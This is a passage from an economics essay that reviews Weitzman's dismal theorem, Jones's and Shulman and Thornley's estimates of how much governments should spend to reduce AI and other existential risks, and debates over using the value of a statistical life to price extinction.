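When qλ is small, w is roughly equal to qλ, so a tenfold error in λ produces a tenfold error in w. When qλ is large, w approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. The formula therefore keeps the combined payment below 100 per cent for Pindyck's twelve catastrophes, each worth 10 per cent of GDP to avoid on its own. A w of 10 per cent implies that qλ is one ninth. For all twelve together qλ is about 1.33, so society would pay 57 per cent of its consumption to remove them, rather than the 120 per cent obtained by adding the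 separate amounts.

These percentages are less extreme than they sound, because w is a share of consumption in the period over which λ is measured. Weitzman notes that economists have to choose this period to estimate the value of a statistical life, and he converts $10 million into 200 years of average income. If λ is a multiple of one year's consumption, then 83 per cent is ten months' consumption, paid once. If the payments are spread over N years, λ becomes λ/N as a multiple of consumption over the whole period, and the yearly share falls. The next table gives the yearly share for a one-off risk of 0.005, ignoring interest and discounting.

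| λ, in years of consumption | Paid over 1 year | Paid over 10 years | Paid over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% | 50% |

Spreading the payments over more years lowers the yearly share but makes it more sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the share by 2.5 if society pays within a year, and by about nine if it pays over fifty years. Spreading does not lower the yearly share if the risk returns every year and society has to pay each time to remove it.

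In 2011 Weitzman did a similar calculation without the curved utility function. He took a 1-in-20 chance of warming of at least 10°C and supposed that such warming would kill everyone. Multiplying 1/20 by 200 years' income gives ten years' income per person. He called the number easy to criticize and "extraordinarily nonrobust". The catastrophe would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, and it would kill everyone rather than one person, which raises it. With the curved utility function included, a society that spread the payment over fifty years would give up about 17 per cent of its consumption each year.

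### The response to Nordhaus

In his direct response to Nordhaus in March 2009, Weitzman saw no need to defend CRRA utility. Nordhaus uses it in all his own climate modelling, so Weitzman wrote that Nordhaus, by objecting to its extreme results, "is making my case for me". If the answer changes with the utility function, Nordhaus's recommendation of gradual emissions cuts also depends on a choice that the evidence does not settle.

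His best example involves no catastrophe. In Nordhaus's model, warming reduces consumption by a percentage, so a richer society can largely make up for it with more goods. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson changed only that assumption, making extra goods a poorer substitute for what warming destroys. With everything else in the model certain, the best policy became much stricter. This is good evidence that climate policy depends on modelling choices, but those choices concern ordinary damage and are little help in determining the value of λ.

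Nordhaus had also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman called this rhetorical excess and listed only a few serious candidates himself. With a finite λ, he can consistently treat each one separately, because the combined cost of several risks is then less than everything society has.

Weitzman's argument about which model to trust is less secure. He says that a policymaker who gives even odds to his fat-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one should lean toward the fat-tailed model, because the consequences of being wrong are so unequal. He compares the policymaker to a homeowner who hears from one expert that fire insurance is essential and from another that it is unnecessary. The homeowner, he says, would be foolish to decide by tossing a coin.

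The same reasoning applies to a disagreement about λ. Let q be 0.005, and suppose the policymaker gives even odds to a λ of 100, which yields 33 per cent, and a λ of 1,000, which yields 83 per cent. Averaging the two utility functions is equivalent to using the average λ, 550, which yields 73 per cent. This is above the midpoint of 58 per cent, so the policymaker does lean toward the higher value, as Weitzman says.

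But this result assumes that an extra unit of consumption today is worth the same on both views. If the loss from extinction is given the same value on both views instead, the answer is 48 per cent, which is below the midpoint. Under the first assumption, which favours Weitzman, a small chance of a very large λ can largely determine the answer. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that λ is 100, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is a million, should pay 98 per cent. This is in effect the dismal theorem again, with uncertainty about λ in place of uncertainty about consumption, and homeowners avoid it because they know roughly what their house is worth.

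Weitzman's practical conclusions were milder than the theorem might suggest. He denied that his ideas supported the view that disaster is inevitable without radical and almost immediate change, and said that the worst outcomes would probably never happen. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis, to test many functional forms for the extremes, and to accept any conclusion that held up across them. By 2014, in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, he claimed only that protection against catastrophe "could in theory" do much to raise the price of carbon emissions, provided the tail is fat enough and η is above 1.

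### Whether a smooth bound avoids the problem

Weitzman also says that bounding utility only replaces infinity with a number that is "arbitrarily large but finite". But with the smooth HARA function that Millner prefers, that number, E[M], can be modest. It is close to 1 when the parameter ν is 1.

Every value of ν implies a value of λ, so the two positions are directly comparable. If death is equivalent to zero consumption, λ is the utility lost when consumption falls to zero, in units of today's consumption. With Millner's η of 4, λ is 1.6 for ν = 1 and 4.7 for ν = 0.25.

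Both figures look far too low beside Weitzman's 100, but the comparison also depends on the length of the period. In a two-period model, each period might reasonably last decades. A value of a statistical life equal to 200 years of income is 4.7 times the income of a 43-year period, so ν = 0.25 fits the value that people put on their own lives. It also gives ordinary risk aversion and an E[M] of only 3.5. But at ν = 1, the same 200 years would have to equal 1.6 periods, so each period would have to last 125 years.

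Extinction might call for a multiple of that price. If the end of civilization is ten times as bad for each person as their own death, λ rises to 47, ν falls to about 0.065, and E[M] rises to about 60. If it is a hundred times as bad, E[M] rises to about 1,200. Over this range, Millner's function is as sensitive to λ as Weitzman says a capped model will be, even though it has no kink and no infinity.

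The choice of λ also determines how small a probability must be before Chichilnisky's theorem guarantees that it cannot change a decision, because with η = 2 the full range of Weitzman's utility function is 1 + λ.

Millner accepts that someone still has to justify the choice of ν. The value of a statistical life can provide that justification if extinction is no worse for each person than their own death. Weitzman thinks extinction is worse but offers no method for estimating how much worse.

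## The case that ordinary values of life justify large spending on AI risk

Some economists and philosophers value survival at no more than the finite price people put on their own lives, and still conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Their argument assumes about a one per cent chance of catastrophe and a fixed price per death, so it does not depend on a fat tail or an infinite loss. If it is right, a bound on utility can answer the dismal theorem without undermining the case for precaution.

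*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives the shortest version of the argument. At the official value of $10 million per death averted, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, to each person, which is more than annual GDP per head of about $85,000. The value can exceed a year's income because the average American has about 40 years left to live. If people face the risk once in the next ten or twenty years, Jones estimates that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year to reduce it could be appropriate.

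Weitzman's formula gives similar figures. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years of consumption. With a λ of 180 years, η = 2 and a 1 per cent risk, society would give up 15 per cent of its consumption for ten years, or 8 per cent for twenty, to eliminate the risk.

This method predates the current concern about AI. The American judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), and Jason Matheny, in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), used values of life to argue for spending a great deal to avoid various existential risks. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, made the argument in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh cited Jones's results as evidence that extinction risk deserves serious attention even without "heroic ethical assumptions", but he did not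 propose a budget.

### From a price to a budget

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. To set a budget, a government also has to know how much of the risk its money would remove. Jones models a society in which each person has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After a period of T years, humanity dies out with probability q(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a utility of V. Society chooses x to maximize

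u(c) + (1 − q(x))βV.

A little more spending costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −q′(x)βV in safety. At the best level of spending the two are equal. Multiplying both by x and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which q falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. Jones suggests cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

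A full solution needs a curve that links spending to risk. Jones assumes that

q = q₀[(1 − f) + f(1 − ξ)^(sT)],

where q₀ is the risk without any spending, f is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share which a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, q₀ is 1 per cent, f and ξ are both one half, T is ten years and η is 2. The value of life falls from 180 to about 122 years' consumption, because people will be ten years older when the risk comes due and Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year.

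The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best amount is 8.3 per cent of GDP. It is zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part, or if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent, because in each case even the first dollar buys too little safety.

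Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in 33 per cent of runs and at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

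Jones also concludes, in the abstract of the chapter he published from this work, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put that 1 per cent at more than $310 billion a year and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

By the short calculation, these budgets cost more than twice what they are worth. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' consumption, or about $88,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

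The cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts the fall in risk from ten years of spending but the utility of only one year's lost consumption, because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption while people pay over a ten-year period. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the right-hand side of the spending rule by ten. The 1.8 per cent becomes 0.18 per cent, and the baseline optimum becomes zero.

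The next table gives Jones's optimal spending for the baseline and ten variations. The last column shows the dollar value of the safety the first dollar buys, using the same assumptions but counting every year's cost. If that value is below one dollar, optimal spending in the model is zero.

| Case | Jones's optimum (share of GDP a year) | Value of safety bought by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
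| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| Money can remove four fifths | 20.8% | $0.68 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 |
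| Risk comes due in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 |
| Risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 |

The first dollar spent on reducing AI risk produces more than a dollar of benefit only in the twelfth case, where Jones adds the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one. In the random runs, about one draw in seven would justify spending anything at all.

The correction doesn't change the $100,000 figure or the general argument, but the result now depends heavily on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, it lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. That curve is a guess, and a pessimistic one about cheap measures, since it takes a full year's GDP to remove a quarter of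 a percentage point. The simpler rule, with its constant effectiveness of 0.01, is more favourable to small budgets. Even after the correction, it supports spending 0.18 per cent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the large numbers by pointing to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

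Jones does not want to dwell on the analogy. The pandemic was short, whereas the AI budget would last for years, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid Covid-19 altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44 per cent of them.

The precedent is also weak evidence for the official value of $10 million per life, because the amount people paid per death averted depends on how well the restrictions worked. Four per cent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If the restrictions lowered the average risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, people paid about $1.1 million per death averted. If they lowered it by a tenth as much, people paid about $11 million, which is close to the official value.

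In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2025), the paper's discussant at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, raised another difference between Covid-19 and AI risk. With Covid-19, people could see who was dying and what the precautions cost. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would be spent on. Lashkari suggested also comparing AI risk with climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters, and on which the United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP.

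### A package with a price tag

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same value of life to a list of actual measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They derive a risk of such a catastrophe of about 1.85 per cent per decade from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war). Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

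Their package would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and then calculate the benefit as follows:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
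3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, the department's main value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

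Shulman and Thornley defend the package's assumed effect with a thought experiment about a great many worlds that differ in all the ways our evidence leaves open. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment makes the assumption clearer but does not provide evidence for it.

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how far spending would reduce risk. Their package costs about 1.3 per cent of one year's GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that sum would lower each person's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley assume 0.055, some twelve times as much. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the package also targets pandemics and nuclear war, but the gap is large enough to decide whether the spending passes a cost-benefit test.

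Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion of spending, of which nearly $300 billion goes to pandemic defences, including a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater. They point out that these defences would pay for themselves just by preventing outbreaks like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No comparable past disaster helps justify the AI programme, but it costs at most $10 billion. On their most cautious values, it breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, which is about a one in 65,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Only someone very pessimistic about safety research would deny that the programme could achieve this.

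Shulman and Thornley also object to a method they find in Matheny's paper. It counts the value of all future generations when calculating a project's cost-effectiveness, then compares the result with the thresholds governments use for projects judged by their benefits to living people. A government that approved every project that passed this test would spend more than most citizens would accept.

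### Deaths in models of growth and disaster

Pindyck simply chose his multiple for deaths. He and Ian Martin later used the value of a statistical life to count lost lives as well as lost consumption. According to Leigh's summary in the Australian Treasury lecture, disasters can then reduce welfare far more than one would estimate from the expected fall in consumption.

As a rough example, if 40 years of life are worth 180 years' consumption, each year of life is worth 4.5 times what the person consumes in it. With η = 2, a disaster that kills 1 per cent of people and leaves the survivors' incomes unchanged is then as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 4.3 per cent for as long as the victims would have lived. A model that tracked only consumption per head would show no loss.

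Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much a planner acting for humanity would pay for a safe AI future. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In the safe future, AI runs the economy and consumption grows by between 5 and 40 per cent a year. In the risky one, growth is the same but people may die out, either at once or later. This willingness to pay is the share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to exchange the risky future for the safe one. The table gives their results for logarithmic utility (η = 1), growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

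| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up every year |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 25% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, then a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |

For the smallest of these risks, the share stays above 10 per cent at every growth and discount rate tested. The payments are less severe than they look, because consumption growing at 30 per cent a year recovers from an 87.5 per cent cut in about seven years. But the payments are for perfect safety, and the model includes no way of buying it.

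For an immediate risk p, the share equals

1 − e^(−p(ln C + g/r)),

where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate, and C is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. The published figures fit a C of about 47,000, as if that level were a dollar a year. Then ln C is 10.8 and g/r is 10, so nearly half of what people would pay for is the growth that AI promises. With no growth, they would give up 66 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk.

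The 10.8 is also the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and is more than twice the 4.5 implied by the official value of a statistical life. With 4.5 instead, the willingness to pay to remove a 10 per cent risk is still very large, though it falls from 87.5 to 77 per cent with growth and from 66 to 36 per cent without growth.

Growiec and Prettner say that with η above 1, which they consider more realistic, the planner would give up almost all consumption or would prefer not to build the AI at all. This result comes from placing the death floor near zero, the sensitivity Weitzman warned about, and not from ordinary values of life. With a C of 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption if η is 1.5, and about 47,000 years' if η is 2. No study of wages or safety equipment has found a value close to either figure. If η is 2 and a year of life is worth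 4.5 years' consumption, Weitzman's formula implies that removing a 10 per cent risk is worth 31 per cent of consumption, leaving growth aside.

### Whether money can buy safety

A reader of *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper ("ooms" are orders of magnitude), asked what the author had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The reader noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. If they are even partly right, some safety spending increases the risk, a possibility that Jones's curve excludes by assumption.

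Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be chosen separately from how AI develops, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change that development, for example by slowing it down. The cost of safety then includes the benefits of AI that people forgo or receive later. A safety budget is also harder to express as a share of GDP, since the most effective measure might be a rule that costs the government little and the industry a lot.

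The probability of catastrophe is uncertain too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, but his own baseline is 1 per cent. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to wording, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. The survey also asked about permanent disempowerment, which a value of life doesn't cover because it applies only to deaths.

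Economists sometimes handle unknown probabilities with ambiguity aversion, which means judging each option by the worst of the probabilities that seem possible. Lashkari suggests applying this rule to AI, but it can recommend less precaution. Suppose one possibility is that the risk is high and money cannot reduce it. That is the worst case at every level of spending, and the best policy in that case is to spend nothing. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours safety spending only if one is confident that the spending works.

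There is better reason to expect diminishing returns. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a pandemic becomes existential only if a pathogen first escapes and then spreads out of control. Each step has a probability of 10 per cent, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point. If AI safeguards overlap in the same way, the first projects could be excellent value even though most of a budget of 8 per cent of GDP would be wasted.

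### Whose values, and what else the money could do

The $10 million is an American price. Multiplying it by a 1 per cent risk and eight billion people gives $800 trillion, about seven years of world output. Poorer people cannot pay American prices for safety, and they do not pay them for ordinary risks. In the studies Lashkari cites, the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. At the upper end, people everywhere would give up the same share of their income, so Jones's percentages would apply worldwide although the dollar amounts would not. At the lower end, people in poorer countries would give up a larger share.

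Jones's utility function is harder to apply to the rest of the world. With η = 2 and a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption, Weitzman's formula puts the death floor at 1/5.5 of American consumption, or about $10,000 a year. Billions of people live on less, and their deaths would be a gain under the function. Lashkari calculates that the observed effect of income on the price of life fits an η of only 0.3 to 0.8, so a single η cannot describe both that effect and the risk aversion that Jones assumes.

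Chevalier (2025), in the published comment *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that he does not say who would do the spending. Each government could pay on behalf of its own citizens, but every country benefits when one of them makes AI safer, so each has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by counting only American lives, and the package still passes. They add that a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though worthwhile for a coalition of countries.

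Passing a cost-benefit test shows that a project is better than leaving the money with taxpayers, but not that it is the best use of the money. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which compares well with many transport and environmental regulations but less well by the standards of medicine. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the benefits come to $412 billion and barely cover the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the package as a whole fails the test unless it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

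The best charities in poor countries set a harder standard because they save a life for about $5,000. Counting everyone in the world, the package would save 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. A donor who cared equally about everyone now alive would fund the charities first, as long as they could save more lives at that price. The AI programme, which would cost $10 billion, might be as cost-effective as the charities. It would also save a life for every $5,000 on average if it had a one in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 5 billion people.

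## The case that a value of statistical life cannot price extinction

The budgets in the last section all depend on a figure of about $10 million per death averted. Economists derived it from people who accept small risks to themselves while everyone around them stays alive. Critics doubt that it is useful for valuing large risks or deaths that leave no survivors.

### How economists estimate the figure

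Until the early 1970s, analysts usually valued a life by the person's expected future earnings. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* (Robinson 1986) quotes results for 1972 that valued the life of a college-educated white man in his late twenties at $475,000 and that of a black man of the same age who had left high school early at $165,000. Because this method counted only lost output, it assigned no cost to the death of a retired person.

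The modern method starts from what people would pay for a little more safety. In *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*, Loomes and Sugden (2022) trace the idea to papers by Jacques Drèze in 1962 and Thomas Schelling in 1968. They credit the British economist Michael Jones-Lee with its first formal theory.

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose that workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,000 in annual pay. Among 10,000 such workers, one more dies each year on average, and together they receive an extra $10 million, which is the VSL. Each worker has accepted only a very small risk, and none has agreed to die for $10 million.

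Other researchers have studied how people use seat belts, buy smoke detectors and choose their driving speed, or have asked them what they would pay. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, and the risks studied are often around 1 in 10,000. Robinson thought in 1986 that the range of published figures was wide enough to justify or reject almost any programme. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 is narrower, from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

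Jones-Lee's theory shows why the result is a slope. Let a person with wealth w have utility L(w) if they live and B(w) if they die, where B can include the satisfaction of leaving money to a family. If the risk of death is q, the rate at which the person would trade wealth for a little more safety is

VSL = (L − B) / [(1 − q)L′ + qB′].

The numerator is the utility lost by dying, and the denominator is the expected marginal utility of money. When q is close to zero and B is zero, the rate is L/L′, which is Weitzman's λ. The formula gives the rate at the person's present wealth and risk, and the rate changes as either changes.

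### Multiplying a slope by a large risk

If λ is 180 years' consumption and the risk of extinction, q, is 1 per cent, multiplying them gives 180 per cent of a year's consumption, which nobody could pay within the year. Weitzman's formula for the most a society would pay, qλ/(1 + qλ), gives 64 per cent. For an average American that is about $36,000, compared with the $100,000 that Jones gets by multiplication.

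Most of the gap comes from the assumption that people pay within one year. If they spread the payments over the 40 years they expect to live, they would give up 4.3 per cent a year. Ignoring interest, that adds up to about $96,000, so the result of the multiplication is only slightly too high.

The figure of 180 per cent is also right in one sense. If death is a hundred times as bad as a 1 per cent risk of it, the loss from the risk, in units of utility, is 1.8 times the value of a year's consumption at today's marginal utility. *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* (Linnerooth 1982) shows that a utilitarian should value large risks this way, by extending the slope observed among people who are almost sure to survive. The result measures how bad the risk is, and it is a mistake only if someone reads it as a sum that people could be asked to pay.

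### Paying to avoid a risk and being compensated for one

The most a person would pay to remove a risk differs from the least they would accept to face it, but for small risks the two amounts are almost equal, so the method can treat them as one number. The next table applies Weitzman's utility function, with η = 2 and λ = 180, to money paid or received within a year.

| Risk of death | Risk multiplied by λ | Most a person would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to face it |
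|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 947% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | No sum is enough |

The last column becomes infinite at a risk of 1 in 181, or about 0.55 per cent. Unlimited consumption would raise this person's utility from 180 to at most 181, whereas a 1 per cent risk of death lowers it by 1.8. Linnerooth, citing Jones-Lee, calls the risk at which compensation becomes impossible the maximum acceptable risk. This maximum rises to about 18 per cent if the person can spread the money over 40 years.

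The payment, by contrast, is always finite. To escape certain death, the person in the table would give up 99.4 per cent of their consumption and live at the death floor. Which of the two amounts to use depends on what people are entitled to. If they already live with the risk and a government offers to reduce it, the payment is the natural measure. If a company proposes to create the risk and people have a right to refuse, the measure is the compensation they would demand, which is higher, and there may be no amount they would accept.

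### Broome's objection

John Broome's *Trying to Value a Life* (1978) uses the case of certain death to attack the whole method. Economists of the time often justified cost-benefit analysis as a compensation test, in which a project is good if the people who gain could pay the people who lose enough to leave nobody worse off. Broome points out that money is no use to the dead, so no finite sum can compensate someone whom a project will certainly kill. The test can therefore never approve such a project, even though some are plainly worth doing.

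The economist Ezra Mishan tried to avoid this result by pricing the risk of death instead of death itself. Since nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, everyone accepts a modest sum for a small risk. Broome replies that this takes advantage of people's ignorance. In his example, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. The project passes if the box stays shut, but its cost is infinite if officials open it. The same method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person.

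Broome thinks money is too limited a measure for the value of life and death, but he does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable. He compares money to roses. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, it would follow only that roses are a poor measure of the value of fine weather, not that its value is infinite.

James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied that the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is whether all those affected would agree to it. Usher (1985) quotes their reply and agrees with it in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*. On this view, people's consent to a risk counts when they give it, even though some would withdraw it if they knew the outcome.

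The reply works well for a safety programme that everyone would help to pay for. It gives much less support to imposing a risk of extinction in return for economic growth, because unanimity would require the consent of all eight billion people alive, including those whose maximum acceptable risk is lower than the proposed risk.

Jones-Lee gave a different answer in *Trying to value a life* (1979). He argued that Broome's paradox arises only for purely selfish victims with no dependants, or with no means of providing for them. Most people care about those they will leave behind, so money keeps some value for them even if they die. Linnerooth accepts the criticism but thinks it changes only the degree of the problem, since a family may need a parent more than it needs the parent's money. She also finds Broome inconsistent, because he allows that a utilitarian might value a life by what the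 person would pay to avoid death, suitably weighted, and she shows that ordinary willingness to pay for small risks leads to that same value.

Broome's main complaint, that pricing a risk to life exploits the victims' ignorance of who they are, has less force for extinction than for a dangerous bridge. In his examples, someone will certainly die, and only the names are unknown. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction, everyone knows they would be among the victims, but nobody knows whether it will happen. A government that prices this risk is not exploiting the ignorance of a few unlucky people, because it shares their uncertainty about whether extinction will occur.

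Another of his examples is stronger. People may treat a one in ten million chance of death as zero and ask for no compensation for it. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of fifty million and record no cost. A one in ten million risk of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a method that relies on the risks individuals notice would price those deaths at zero.

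In *How to value a person's life* (2022), Broome restates the problem in terms of expected utility. The badness of a risk is proportional to its probability, but the compensation people require rises faster, because the money is less likely to be of use to them as the risk grows. He now says that willingness to pay contains useful information about how people value their lives, provided that analysts adjust it for what money is worth to each person. In 1978, he had called such valuations worthless.

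### When the policy changes the risk only slightly

Defenders of the method answer the worry about large risks by pointing out that no realistic policy removes the whole danger from AI. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, and valuing a reduction of that size is an ordinary use of the VSL. Shulman and Thornley's package relies on a change of about this size.

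The utility function confirms this. With λ at 180, people would pay 15.4 per cent of a year's consumption for the reduction in risk, while multiplying λ by the reduction gives 18 per cent. If they pay over ten years, the figures are 1.78 and 1.80 per cent a year. The change in risk is still about ten times as large as those in many VSL studies, but $10,000 a person is a good approximation of what people would pay. The gap between payment and compensation also becomes too small to matter.

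This defence applies to each reduction separately, but not to all ten combined. As with Pindyck's twelve catastrophes, the separate payments cannot simply be added, and people would pay only the 64 per cent calculated above for all ten.

VSL also depends on the existing level of risk. In Jones-Lee's formula, if nobody values money after death, VSL is proportional to 1/(1 − q), where q is the background risk of death. A background risk of 1 per cent raises VSL by about 1 per cent, but a risk of 50 per cent doubles it. People who think AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing them should therefore pay twice as much for each percentage-point reduction in risk as they would if they faced no background risk.

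Linnerooth would discount that increase in ordinary cases, because a dollar that is worth little to a dying patient could still pay for a school or for someone else's safety. After an extinction nobody is left to use the dollar, so the increase is easier to defend. However, it applies only to money that people would otherwise have spent after the catastrophe, since money they would have spent before it keeps its full value.

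### Deaths that leave no heirs

Jones-Lee's reply to Broome assumes that someone survives to inherit. In an extinction the heirs die too, so money left to them is worth nothing. His reply therefore fails for extinction, and considering only a small change in probability does not fix it, because the problem comes from the outcome being risked.

The formula implies that a value of statistical life understates the loss from extinction. A worker who dies in an accident leaves a family that goes on living, perhaps with insurance money, and the worker's B reflects that. In an extinction B is lower, so the loss L − B is larger. Suppose a mother regards her child's death as being as bad as her own. Extinction is then twice as bad for her as a fatal accident at work, and she would pay twice as much to prevent it.

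But an analyst cannot simply double the total, because the child's life is already counted at its own value. Linnerooth warns that adding what relatives would pay may count the same concern twice. There was also little evidence of how much people value another person's life when the method took shape. In 1985 Usher knew of only one attempt to measure this, a study of relatives' willingness to donate kidneys.

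Another effect lowers the true figure. Part of what people pay for their own safety is meant to spare their families grief and hardship, and that part no longer applies if nobody survives. For most parents this is probably the smaller effect, since someone who wants to stay alive for the sake of a child presumably cares even more that the child lives. On balance, the absence of heirs makes the true figure higher than VSL for people with families and changes it little for people without them.

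In his 2022 lecture, Broome values the world by how well each person's life goes, and sets aside any further value that human cultures or the human species may have. He says his account may therefore miss some of the badness of human extinction. Wages cannot measure the missing part, because a worker who takes a dangerous job does not put music, science or the legal system at risk. Any value these have in themselves has to be added to VSL, and no market shows how large it is.

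Shulman and Thornley propose another upward adjustment, for the manner of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually worse. Shulman and Thornley think deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics also warrant a higher value. They don't extend the point to AI, and doing so would be difficult without knowing how people would die.

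### Whether it is worse for deaths to come together

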